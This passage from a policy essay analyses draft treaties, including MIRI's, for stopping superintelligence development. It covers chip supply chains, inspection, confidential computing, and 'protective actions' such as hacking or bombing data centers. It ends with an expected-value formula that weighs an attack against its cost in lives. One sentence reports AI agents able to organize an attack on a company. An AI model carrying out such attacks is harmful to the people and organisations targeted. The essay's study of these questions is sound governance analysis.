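The drafts partly accept this. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many were free to download. Scher and colleagues say nobody can feasibly stop people from using those models, so they limit only further training, which needs chips. An algorithm is even harder to confine, since a researcher can remember it.

Relying on chips also means assuming that running an existing model is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research that would lead to superintelligence. That judgment needs revisiting, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could organize an attack on another company. If a finished model can substantially improve AI by itself, inspectors would have to check what every large cluster uses its models for, including clusters that do no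 training. Scher and colleagues say this would be much harder than detecting the creation of a new model.

Training data is as easy to copy as weights, but owners often have good reasons to keep it private, since it may include medical records, trade secrets or military documents. Under the draft treaty, a government that wanted to train a model of moderate size would have to let the inspectorate see its code and data under supervision. If the government refused, the inspectorate could forbid the run. The government would be trading information for permission to use chips. "Confidential computing", in which a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and reveals only the result, could help with this exchange. Inspectors could test a model without taking a copy, although Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that hackers could break the current versions.

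The exchange works only for training that a government has declared. A government that refuses inspection and trains in secret isn't asking for permission, and it holds the records that would show what it has done. It could use them to bargain, as Iran did when it offered its camera recordings in return for sanctions relief. A custodian should concede little for these records, because the government can edit them before handing them over. They would be more credible if the government had been sending fingerprints of them to an outside body all along, but a government planning to refuse would have no reason to do that.

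### Who controls the chips

Inducement works best when the custodian is the spoiler's only source of what it wants. This was nearly true of RENAMO in Mozambique, but UNITA had its own income from diamonds. MIRI's treaty is meant to create this dependence through chips. Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and run them under monitoring, while everyone else would face a presumption of refusal for both the chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet, which would otherwise let a refuser use chips without owning them.

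Few industries are as easy to control as AI chips. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominated the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Building a competitor to any of these companies would take years, so control in 2026 still rests largely with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The condition holds quite well for a country with no chip industry.

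Even there it works slowly. Chips last only a few years, but a country that refuses inspection keeps the ones it has. If a fifth of the original stock wore out each year, a country that started with 100,000 chips would still have 40,000 after three years, far more than it would need to break the treaty's limit.

China is the hard case because it makes its own AI chips. The drafts list CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Huawei chips, among the clusters a government would have to declare. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Without such machines, Chinese factories can still make AI chips, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers.

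The effect of denying a state foreign chips depends on what the custodian is trying to prevent. A state needs hundreds of thousands of chips to keep up with the leading companies, and being denied foreign ones would probably hold it back for years. But it needs only 10,000 chips as good as the H100 to pass 10^26 operations in four months. A state that can make that many doesn't need the custodian's rewards. It could also sell chips to other refusers, much as Zaire's ruler helped UNITA by letting it move diamonds and weapons through his country.

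The version by Scher and colleagues therefore makes China one of the custodians. With China and the United States on the same side, nearly every other country would have nowhere else to buy the chips. But the sole-source condition would then depend on two rivals continuing to agree, and on neither breaking the agreement to profit from sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a successor to the H100, to approved customers in China.

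### Protective actions

If sanctions and denial fail, both drafts authorize what they call protective actions. A member could hack a project, seize its chips or bomb its data center if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, was building superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions on which it would stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first, and it would remain a legitimate target afterward.

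Stedman proposed either defeating a total spoiler by force or going on without it. Supporters of protective actions can fairly say that going on without it is useless here, because the others would still die if the spoiler succeeded. Destroying a party's chips works whatever the party wants, while fines and sanctions have to change its calculations. Scher and colleagues also argue that a threat deters better when the treaty states it openly, and that written conditions make it harder to abuse. They want it to deter even leaders who wrongly believe superintelligence would be good for them. Data centers are large and visible, and Scher and colleagues think an attacker could probably shut one down without much other damage.

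Iran's experience suggests the opposite. Inspectors lost access after each attack and still can't say where much of the uranium is. A bombed government could move its surviving chips more easily than Iran could move its canisters, and the model weights would survive on any drive someone had carried out. The threat of attack would also give governments that had limited aims and had done nothing wrong a new reason not to declare their clusters, because a complete list of clusters is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but both had missiles to deter an attack on them.

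The drafts also let an attacking member decide for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council would review the decision afterward. The invasion of Iraq shows the risk. In the version by Scher and colleagues, where the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful. The drafts appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not yet happened. States outside the treaty would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

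Much of the disagreement comes down to a calculation. Let s be the chance that the suspected site is really running a banned project, b the chance that the project would produce superintelligence if nobody attacked it, k the chance that the result would kill everyone, and q the chance that an attack would prevent it. An attack saves more lives than it costs if

s × b × k × q × 8 billion > C

where C is the number of deaths to expect from the attack, including any war that follows. Suppose that the only evidence is a refusal, so s is 43 percent, and that an attack works half the time. If the refuser has nuclear weapons, there might be a 5 percent chance of a war that kills 500 million people, which makes C 25 million. Someone who shares MIRI's fears might set b at 20 percent and k at 90 percent. The left side is then about 310 million, and the attack looks justified. A skeptic might set b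 at 1 percent and k at 10 percent, which gives 1.7 million, and the attack looks reckless. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure b or k.

The formula also favors attacks on weak countries. If the refuser cannot retaliate and C is only 100,000, the formula supports bombing it after one refusal, even with the skeptic's figures. Anyone who counts all future generations among the lives at stake will conclude that almost any suspicion justifies almost any attack. Custodians who reasoned that way would be as indifferent to losses as a total spoiler.

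C would be enormous for the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips. If either refused inspection, the other could withhold its signature on training runs, impose sanctions or resume training itself. MIRI's researchers consider resumed training the most likely way for everyone to die.
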